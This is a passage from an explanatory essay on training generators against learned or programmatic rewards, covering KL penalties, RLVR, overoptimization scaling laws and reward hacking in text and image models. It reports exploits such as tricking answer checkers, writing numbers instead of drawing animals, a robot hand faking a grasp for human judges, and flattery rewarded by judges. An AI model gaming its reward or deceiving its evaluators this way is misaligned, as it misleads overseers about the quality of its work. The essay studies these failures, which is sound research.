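This protection can end suddenly. Consider a simplified model with two options, the exploit and everything else, in which training directly adjusts the log-odds of the exploit. The average update to the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's probability, so it is about 10,000 times smaller at one in a million than at 1%. An exploit that starts at one in a million spends 99.99% of the time it takes to reach half of all replies below 1%. Developers who occasionally inspected a few dozen replies could see nothing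 wrong for almost the whole run.

The size of the reward may also matter less than the formula suggests. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If only one reply in the group gets a nonzero reward, the division cancels the reward's size, so rewards of 10 and 1,000 produce almost the same update. This should weaken the effect of heavy-tailed errors, but an exploit that scores only slightly higher than a legitimate reply can also be strongly reinforced.

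### Whether current training keeps the penalty

Much recent work trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known solutions or code with tests. Researchers using this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), have often dropped the KL penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the penalty matters with a learned reward model because it keeps replies within the range where that model is reliable. That reason doesn't apply when a program checks the answers.

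Other researchers give different reasons for dropping the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty would discourage behavior that the starting model rarely produces, such as answering quickly. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) used two graphics processors, which didn't have enough memory to hold a second copy of the model.

Some recent methods still use the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to each token, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it a key ingredient of such training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in small experiments starting from untrained networks, GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term measured drift from the policy that generated the latest samples, so it stabilized training without keeping the policy close to a starting model. These are all research methods, and they don't establish what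 the largest companies do.

Programs that check answers make mistakes too. A math checker that compares only final answers will accept a lucky guess. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest competition questions their models solved. For a model trained with RLVR, they found a correct answer with valid reasoning on only four of six questions.

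### How far training moves a policy

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from another source. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a simulated robot task. The reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. As the models improved at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the fine-tuned ones lost much more.

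The reinforcement-learning models had also drifted less in KL divergence for the same gain in accuracy. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues tried four training methods on the science questions. The two methods that used the model's own samples caused less drift than the two that used outside answers, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers.

They also proved that, under idealized conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. If every policy is possible, this is the starting model restricted to its successful replies. Those replies, including any the checker wrongly accepts, keep their relative probabilities. The formula for the best policy gives the same result as β approaches zero.

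Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and tricks the checker 0.1% of the time. After ideal training, the trick accounts for about 0.5% of its replies. On a harder question that it answers correctly only 0.001% of the time, with the same 0.1% trick rate, the trick would account for 99%. In both cases, the trained policy is as close to the starting model as a policy that always passes the checker can be. Staying close therefore prevents exploitation only if correct answers were much more common than the trick to begin with.

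Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image task and 71% in language models, measured in the reverse direction, which averages over the starting model's replies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that models trained with reinforcement learning drift and forget less than fine-tuned models, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting. Neither study tested the largest models or measured exploitation.

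Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR finds new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their starting models with one attempt, but fewer with many attempts. On one math benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. For two competition problems they examined closely, the starting model was also likely to give the trained model's answers.

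On this evidence, RLVR resembles a search through the starting model's existing range of answers. Adding a small KL penalty did not preserve that range. Accuracy on one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below that of the model trained without a penalty. A KL penalty averages over the policy's own replies, so it rises little when the policy stops giving some of the starting model's replies. If the policy drops half of those replies, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.69 nats. This may explain why the penalty did not preserve the range, but not why pass@128 was lower with the penalty than without it.

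In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that this overall decline hides real gains. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. One success in eight samples suggests a p of about 1/8, which already makes pass@256 almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise it, but does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

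This concentration also suggests that training doesn't reach the ideal result of Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, in which successful replies keep their relative odds. Common solutions appear in more samples and get more reinforcement, so rare ones become less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a model that settles on a wrong approach before it samples the rare correct one.

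Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems with no success among the current samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. These gains may not be new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

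For safety, it may not matter much whether such a solution is new or was merely very rare. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training can reach solutions that were practically out of reach. A multi-step solution requires every step to succeed, so small improvements multiply. A model that gets each of ten steps right 25% of the time finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 75%, the model finds the whole solution 5.6% of the time.

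By the same arithmetic, a ten-step exploit could become likely without the model ever having sampled it or earned a reward for it, because training on other problems had made its steps more likely. A search through a fixed generator can't do this because the generator's prior doesn't change. It is plausible that training strengthens exploits this way, but the experiments supporting the mechanism studied correct reasoning.

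*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes the final distribution over outputs but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors largely as they were. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard RLVR to problems on which the model produces no correct sample, leaving nothing to reinforce, and proposes ordering the training problems to get around this. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect probably depends on the starting point. Training makes solutions more reliable where the model already succeeds, and may produce new behavior on problems just beyond its reach. Yue and colleagues' results therefore describe particular training runs from 2025 and don't establish a general limit on how far reinforcement learning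 can change a model.

### Learning from a score and searching for one

A policy can be the product of a search without itself searching. In 2022 Turner drew this distinction for graders, his term for anything that rates plans or behavior. Developers can use a grader during training, so that high ratings reinforce whatever produced them, or they can build an agent whose goal is to find plans that the grader rates highly. Turner objects to the second design because such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

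He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and as he gets smarter, he looks for ways to impress her without working. Another child values hard work itself. He might still misjudge a plan, but he isn't searching for plans that would fool his mother or himself.

Policy training could in principle produce either child, and it reinforces highly rated replies in both cases. Turner's distinction is therefore less relevant to exploits found during training than to how the model acts afterward, in situations nobody has sampled or rated.

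Beren Millidge makes a similar distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer each time it faces a new problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer does the heavy computation in advance by learning a function from problems to answers, then applies that function to each new problem. Best-of-n and latent search are direct, while a trained policy is amortized. Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer because their training data and ability to generalize limit them, whereas more computing power lets a direct optimizer depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior.

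One commenter on the post objected that modeling a distribution isn't inherently benign, since almost any behavior, including a dangerous optimizer's, can be described as a distribution. Another noted that in reinforcement learning, developers use extra computing power mostly to gather more experience. If that experience includes the exploits that a direct search would find, the policy will learn them.

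A trained network might also search internally. Millidge thought current network designs made this difficult within a single pass, but he described step-by-step reasoning in text as a basic form of direct optimization. Models that reason at length before answering are now common, so the line between the two kinds of optimization is less clear than when he wrote.

Developers can also search a trained policy's outputs directly, and the effects of training and search compound. In the one-in-a-million example, the best policy at β = 1 produces the exploit 2.2% of the time. If developers sample 50 replies from that policy and keep the one with the highest reward, they get the exploit 66% of the time. Sampling 50 replies from the starting model would produce it only 0.005% of the time.

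## What happens when generators are trained against learned scores

Developers usually can't tell in advance how well a KL penalty will protect a policy. Researchers have therefore trained generators against a learned score and then had people, or a more trusted model, judge the results. True quality usually rises for a while and then falls. The bad outputs are seldom static or gibberish. Text and image generators fail in similar ways.

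### Summaries that ended in "pls halp"

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. The reward was the score from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicted people's choices between summaries, minus a KL penalty. They varied the penalty's strength and had people judge each policy's summaries.

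Weakening the penalty raised the reward model's ratings, as expected. People's preference for the summaries rose at first, then fell even as the predicted ratings kept rising.

At the extreme, the summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", but they still gave the rough gist of the post. Training did not produce random tokens, the textual counterpart of static.

This result supports the KL penalty, but human judgments were used both to train the reward model and to run the final test. The experiment could therefore detect summaries that the reward model overrated, but not ones that people overrated too. If people liked precise-sounding details and didn't check them against the post, a policy that invented such details would have counted as an improvement.

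### A trusted model in place of people

Measuring a whole curve this way takes many human judgments. In October 2022, the same month he defended Soares's demand for a maximally facelike image, Leo Gao published a method that needs fewer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model's replies against a proxy and measured the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

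Let K be the KL divergence from the starting model and d its square root. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

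The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 5 nats, or about 400 samples, losing the entire gain would take 20 nats, or about 1.3 billion samples. Reinforcement learning avoids this rapid growth in the number of samples because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Its curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If both trends continued, training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would erase the gain.

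Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with the proxy's size, while β fell by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. Even a small fall in β moves the peak a long way, as these made-up values with α = 1 show:

| β | KL at the peak, in nats | Gold gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 2/5 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
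| 1/3 | 55 | 2.46 | 403 |

More data helped too, once a proxy had at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, it hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

A better generator, by contrast, gave no extra protection against the reward model's errors. When Gao and colleagues used a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the larger policy started with better replies and gained less from training. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about today's much larger models, but it counts against the idea that a stronger generative model will by itself keep a policy from exploiting its reward model's errors.

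They also found that the KL penalty had little benefit beyond stopping early. At the same divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, but the penalized ones had higher proxy scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It's compatible with the summary experiment, in which policies with stronger penalties did better because they stayed closer to the starting policy, since stopping sooner might have worked just as well.

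### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among replies with a given proxy score, the expected true gain is then:

proxy gain × (variance of true score) / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance, 80% of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score. The true score therefore rises less than the proxy does, but further optimization never lowers it.

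Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may rate a very long answer highly even when a short one would be better. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write such long answers in other experiments. This is the text equivalent of AlexNet's "baseball" images, in which the search repeated a real feature of baseballs far more often than any photograph does.

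The gold model belongs to the same family of language models as the proxies, so they may share errors that the experiment would not detect. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they caution that the trends in these curves may not hold for models that can.

### Later measurements on language models

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that this does not avoid the problem. With GPT-4 as the judge, the quality of the replies showed the same rise and fall. The reinforcement-learning formula fit the results well, but so did a curve of the best-of-n form, so the exact shape is less certain than the decline.

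Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A tight KL budget may therefore leave a policy with mostly crude ways to raise its score, such as writing longer responses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of preference data can justify. In their simplified model, each reply's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a comparison is informative only about the two replies in it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain is at most:

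σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because a policy that drifts only K nats can't concentrate enough on the best replies, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M replies. The logarithm appears because the best of N draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as N grows.

If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget above about 13 nats can't raise the bound further. The theory doesn't predict how far quality falls beyond that budget.

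To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which form is right, while linear growth in M explained only 57%. Growth was still slow when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. But they tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies, not policy training, and no people judged the results.

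### Two ways to train an image generator

Image generators make these failures easier to see. The simpler way to train one is to sample images, score them and make the better ones more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, did this by treating each denoising step as an action. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, but each step draws the next image from a bell curve with a known mean and variance, so the probability of that step is easy. If r(x₀) is the finished image's reward and θ stands for the generator's weights, one sampled image changes the weights in the direction:

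r(x₀) · sum over steps of ∇ log p(x_next | x_current)

where the gradient is taken with respect to θ. This is called a policy gradient. It needs only the reward's value, so the reward can be anything a computer can measure, such as the size of the image file.

The alternative is to calculate how each weight affects the reward. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, ran the reward's gradient back through the sampling process:

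1. The generator turns random noise into an image in 50 denoising steps.
2. The reward model scores the image.
3. The gradient runs back through the reward model and then through the last few denoising steps.
4. The computer adjusts a small set of weights added to the frozen generator, an arrangement called LoRA.

The gradient exploded when run through all 50 steps, and using only the last step gave the best results for the computing time. This method changes the model's weights and so affects every later image, unlike the search over a diffusion model's noise, which uses much the same gradient.

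Both teams started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and this is what their images became:

| Reward | Training | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Small file size | Policy gradients | Backgrounds disappeared and the rest became smooth |
| Large file size | Policy gradients | Fine noise and sharp edges |
| Predicted aesthetic rating | Policy gradients | Natural pictures turned into artistic drawings |
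| Match between the prompt and a vision-language model's description | Policy gradients | More faithful to the prompt, but cartoon-like |
| Predicted aesthetic rating | Backpropagation | Better at first, then nearly the same image every time |
| Predicted human preference | Backpropagation | More colorful and less photorealistic |
| A classifier's confidence in "cat", for prompts such as "mouse" | Backpropagation | Animals that kept their shape but gained cat-like textures |

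The noisy images satisfy the reward, like the black images that Zhai and colleagues got by rewarding darkness, so they don't result from an error in a learned score. It is harder to judge whether the drawings do. The aesthetic predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and most of the highest-rated images were artwork, so the generator moved toward something people had rated highly.

Black and colleagues found a much clearer exploit in their counting test. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, judged the images. The generator learned to write the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. LLaVA accepted these images, though a person who counted the animals would not be fooled. Wybitul and colleagues' search on Gemma also sometimes produced images of words in place of the thing they describe.

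When Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs pixel by pixel to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, the changes hardly affected people's answers. Clark and colleagues' generator fooled the same kind of classifier with cat fur texture that anyone can see. They attribute this to the classifier's heavy reliance on texture. Training with a generative prior still exploited the classifier's weakness, but in a more natural-looking way.

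It's less clear which way of training exploits a reward more. Backpropagation raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient method, so it also reaches the overoptimized stage sooner. Some researchers suspect backpropagation is more prone to exploiting the reward because it follows the reward's gradient directly, as pixel ascent does. A fair test would compare the images at the same learned score. When Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning that way, the two methods looked much more alike than at the same KL divergence.

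Black and colleagues also report that training can improve a generator on a prompt it had always failed. The original model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because there was no success to reinforce. Training on many prompts together did improve the results for it. Skills learned on easier prompts evidently carried over, and the steps needed to exploit a learned score might carry over in the same way.

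### Distorted rackets and merged bodies

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one generator. Reward hacking means raising a reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

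- HPS, a network trained to predict which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mostly improved its own kind of measurement. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well, and the run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and ORM rewards led to simple scenes with one central object, which scored worse on human preference and aesthetics.

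All four setups also produced artifacts, meaning visible structural flaws. Tennis rackets came out bent, limbs appeared twice, and one image merged a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not correct them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with artifacts and one without, and tested which image various rewards preferred:

| Reward | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image |
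|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS was little better than chance at scoring the unflawed image higher. The aesthetic predictor preferred the flawed image more often than chance would explain, so training against it could make artifacts more common. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score (a person with a bear's head, for example, still counts as a person and a bear), so in those cases they would neither encourage nor discourage artifacts.

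A small image generator makes these mistakes even before reward training. A good generative prior might prevent them, since photographs contain no such bodies. Reward training exerts no pressure to remove them if the reward can't detect them, and it may reinforce them if they happen to accompany brighter colors or easily detected objects.

Training raised realism scores on WISE, a separate benchmark that scores images from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.36, and the four trained models scored between 0.41 and 0.48. Either the rewards did some good along with the harm, or the benchmark misses some of the same flaws. Hong and colleagues base their account of the damage partly on inspecting the images.

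### Penalties, ensembles and early stopping

Several teams have tried to keep the gains and avoid the collapse, most simply by stopping training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this ends training before the images collapse but leaves the causes in place. Developers also need a measure other than the reward to tell when quality has peaked, because the reward keeps rising.

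Clark and colleagues tried early stopping and a KL penalty, but preferred to reduce the effect of training afterward by scaling down the LoRA weights. These weights are added to the original ones, so multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model partway between the original and the trained version. Users can choose this number by eye, as they do a guidance scale, but this helps only with problems they can see.

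Combining rewards works if their errors differ. HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier and more moderate gains than either alone, but the images were still oversaturated because the training favored the HPS score. The artifacts also remained because neither reward reliably penalizes them. Aouad and colleagues cite similar findings for language models, where ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization but, according to the title of one study, did not eliminate it.

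Hong and colleagues had more success with ArtifactReward (last row of the table), which targets the flaws that the other rewards missed. They took a general vision-language model, collected about 200 images with and without artifacts, and had a program refine the model's instructions until the model could tell the two kinds apart. When they added ArtifactReward to the four setups, the realism scores rose to between 0.56 and 0.58. With HPS, the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so some of the earlier appeal may have come from the same exaggeration. ArtifactReward is also a learned score, and it ranked the flawed image first in 39 of 202 pairs, so a generator trained for longer might learn to exploit its errors.

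### Noise, degenerate outputs and misleading ones

The failures fall into three groups, according to what a person sees in the images. The first is noise, which has no recognizable content. Pixel search usually produces noise, but trained generators rarely do. The closest example here is the fine noise that Black and colleagues got by rewarding large files, though that noise did make the files larger, as intended.

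Degenerate outputs are fluent or fairly realistic but plainly worse than what the generator produced before. They include the "pls halp" summaries, overlong answers, oversaturated pictures and nearly identical animals. Most documented failures are of this kind. Many exaggerate a quality, such as detail or color, that the judge rightly rewarded in moderation.

Misleading outputs look reasonable, but the judge is wrong about what they contain or achieve. Examples include the text that names a number and the mouse with cat-like fur. Some failures don't fit neatly into one group. For example, a picture with a duplicated limb can look convincing at first but clearly wrong on a second look.

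This pattern suggests that a generative prior changes which adversarial optima a search finds first, rather than preventing them. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how that could happen. Suppose ordinary outputs have a reward of 0. One output in 1,000 is degenerate, with a reward of 4. One in a million is misleading, with a reward of 6. One in 10^100 is noise, with a reward of 12. As β falls, the best policy's outputs change like this:

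| β | Ordinary | Degenerate | Misleading | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.04% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 24% | 72% | 4% | Almost none |
| 0.2 | Almost none | 4% | 96% | Almost none |
| 0.02 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost 100% |

A search with no prior would choose the noise first, because it has the highest reward. With the prior, noise comes last, and in real training it would probably never appear, because the generator would never sample it. The order of the degenerate and misleading outputs depends entirely on the invented numbers. If both were equally common, the misleading outputs would take over first.

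### Whether people would notice

The examples don't show easily noticed exploits appearing first and subtle ones later, an order that would make it fairly safe for developers to stop at the first sign of trouble. The "pls halp" summaries were impossible to miss, but they came from policies that had already drifted a long way. The collapse to a single image also came late, and it is obvious only to someone who looks at several images side by side.

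How easily people notice an exploit seems to depend more on whether they share the judge's error. The text that fooled LLaVA doesn't fool people, because they can count the animals themselves. Better judges should stop making such errors, because people can see and label them, and the errors that remain would increasingly be ones that people make too. This is an inference, and the experiments with gold models can't test it because they don't involve people.

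At least one example involves human judges. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball by moving between the ball and the camera. The policy started from scratch, so an exploit can look plausible without any generative prior.

A language model's prior might prevent some exploits of this kind and encourage others. An elaborate scheme to deceive the judges would be very unlikely at the start. But people often flatter each other, state false beliefs with confidence and cite sources that nobody checks, and a model trained on their writing can do all of this from the beginning. If 1% of its replies already contain an error that the judges reward, a policy that always gives such replies can have a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the original model, compared with 13.8 for an exploit that starts at one in a million replies.

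## Whether the search can reach good outputs unlike the training data

A generative prior disfavors rare outputs, whether they are nonsense or ideas nobody has thought of yet. Leo Gao, who doubted that learned scores could withstand optimization, argued in the 2022 discussion of face generators that the prior works by giving up quality for typicality. A portrait loses little quality this way, because good portraits look much alike. The loss could be large for a plan or a scientific idea that is valuable because it differs from earlier ones.

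Gao also predicted that developers could hardly guide a diffusion model to good images of faces if they had trained it on every kind of image except faces.

### What a preference for typical outputs costs

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy keeps two replies with equal reward in the same proportion as the starting model did. Suppose the starting model gives a brilliant reply a probability of one in a trillion and an exploit one in a million. If both get the same reward, the exploit remains a million times as likely as the brilliant reply, whatever the value of β. For the two to be equally likely, the brilliant reply's reward must be higher by β × ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8β.

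David Johnston, another participant, replied that regularization often improves results. This can happen when the judge is less reliable about unusual proposals. Suppose the quality of proposals averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A judge gives a familiar proposal 7, with a typical error of 1, and an unusual one 9, with a typical error of 3. If quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, the best estimates of the proposals' true quality are 6.0 and 5.4, so the familiar one is the better choice. If the judge's typical error on the unusual proposal were also 1, its estimate would be 7.0 and it would be the better choice. Caution about unusual outputs therefore lowers quality mainly when the judge could have assessed them well.

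Jacob Cannell, who had defended diffusion planners, answered that developers can retrain a generator on its own outputs. If each round trains the generator to imitate the top-scoring tenth of its outputs, an output can become up to ten times as common per round. Twelve rounds could make the brilliant reply common, but an exploit with the same score would need only six.

Cannell was thinking of planners that practice inside a learned model of the world and so would not be limited to actions people have thought of. He noted that their plans would become more and more biased toward whatever the judge scores highly, but thought developers could adjust for this.

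### Guiding a generator toward something it has never seen

OpenAI had run an experiment similar to Gao's a year earlier. *GLIDE* (2021) describes a text-to-image diffusion model and a smaller version meant for public release. To make misuse harder, the developers removed pictures of people from the smaller model's training data. They tried prompts designed to get around this filtering and never got a recognizable human.

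They then guided the filtered model with CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered images. The combination produced some face-like objects and some recognizable expressions. The images were often more recognizable when the same CLIP guided a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet, whose photographs often include people.

The result somewhat supports Gao's position, but CLIP was a poor guide because it had not learned to interpret the noisy, half-finished images that guidance relies on. Even the ImageNet model needed much extra engineering to produce recognizable pictures. In a separate test with the full-sized model, CLIP guidance raised CLIP's own score far more than classifier-free guidance did, yet people preferred the classifier-free images for both realism and fit to the caption. Classifier-free guidance would not have helped with faces, because it amplifies what the generator has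 learned about a prompt.

A narrower generator stayed even closer to its training data. In *GUIDE*, Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on goldfish and tiger sharks, then guided it with equal strength toward both one of the two fish and a class it had never seen. Every image was still a goldfish or a shark, but some had the oblong shape of a baguette or a background of hay or snow. Half the guidance was toward fish because the goal was to make fish that resembled other classes, to help a classifier remember old categories. Guidance toward "baguette" alone might have moved the images further from the training data, or might have produced nonsense.

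Generators do much better at new combinations of familiar features. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on small pictures of circles that varied in size, color and background. The training data contained four of the eight possible combinations. The model drew the other four accurately when prompted, including one that differed from every training class in at least two features. A face is harder to assemble this way, because a data set without people may contain few of its parts.

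Other experiments suggest that diffusion models can produce faces without being trained on them if something else supplies enough detail. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, used a model trained on bedrooms to restore photographs of faces. They hid 70% of the pixels, added noise to the rest and searched for starting noise that the model would turn into an image matching the visible pixels. Early in the search the image had the straight edges and box-like shapes of a bedroom, and these gradually gave way to a face.

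The restored faces were nearly as accurate as those from a face-trained model, scoring 32.8 decibels against 33.8 on a standard logarithmic measure. But when Jia and colleagues hid one large square of a church photograph and used the face-trained model to restore it, the model filled the gap with something face-like.

The difference is how much information the visible pixels provide about the correct image. A 256 by 256 color image with 30% of its pixels visible provides about 59,000 numbers. If each number favors the correct image over a wrong one by 0.01 nats, together they contribute 590 nats. That outweighs a prior under which the wrong image is a million times as likely, a preference of only 13.8 nats. The researchers also tried to enlarge 16 by 16 images, which provide 768 numbers. At the same rate, those contribute 7.7 nats, too little to outweigh the prior, and the mismatched models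 did fail at that task. When a large square is missing, many pixels are still visible, but they provide little information about what was inside it.

Jia and colleagues also found that images from the bedroom and face models have almost the same correlations between neighboring pixels. The bedroom model could therefore fill small gaps smoothly, much as the layers in Direct Ascent Synthesis do, while the face itself came from the visible pixels.

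This shows that a generator's range can include good images that are nothing like its training data, but not that a classifier could find them, since the label "face" specifies far less than 59,000 pixel values from one particular face. When a task leaves part of an image undetermined, the prior tends to fill it with features like those in its training data. *Deep Unfolding with Normalizing Flow Priors for Inverse Problems* (2021) reports that a face-trained model filled gaps in anime faces with natural noses and eyes. A blurred picture leaves less to fill in, and *FB-GDM* (2026) reports that a face-trained model sharpened 30 pictures of other subjects without adding anything face-like.

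### Changing the generator instead of its input

Gao's prediction concerns a generator with fixed weights. Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, describe the same limit for StyleGAN. A search over its latents can turn a wolf into a lion if the training data contained both, but a generator trained on dogs will not produce cats. Gal and colleagues therefore retrained the generator's weights using CLIP and a written description, with no pictures of the new category.

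Simply rewarding images that matched the description failed. CLIP's score rose because the generator added small pixel patterns that fooled it, and nothing in the objective discouraged the generator from making the same image every time. So they kept a frozen copy of the original generator and gave both copies the same latent. If ΔI is the difference between CLIP's responses to the two images and ΔT is the difference between its responses to two words, such as "dog" and "cat", the new loss is:

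1 − cosine similarity(ΔI, ΔT)

To lower this loss, every dog has to change in the direction that leads from "dog" to "cat". Turning every dog into the same image no longer works, because the direction to that image differs from dog to dog. A pixel pattern that fools CLIP is also harder to find, since it would have to work on every image the generator makes. The method turned photographs into sketches, people into werewolves and dogs into many other animals. When the target was cats, the retrained generator produced a mixture of cats, dogs and animals in between, and Gal and colleagues had to add another network to steer the latents toward the cats.

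A learned judge can thus help a generator produce a category missing from its training data, at least when that category is similar to one it already produces. The information about cats came from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. The frozen copy provided a reference point for measuring change but, unlike a KL penalty, did not keep the new images close to the old ones.

A few real examples can replace the judge. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained an image generator on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out nearly all artwork, then adapted it to each of 17 painters using between 9 and 50 paintings. In 76.2% of comparisons, people thought the adapted model's pictures matched the painter's style better than those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art but was given only the painter's name. When a stronger method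 also gave Stable Diffusion an example, people chose the adapted model only 31.5% of the time. Earlier training on art therefore still helped, but about 22 paintings on average made up for most of its absence.

### Designed proteins in the laboratory
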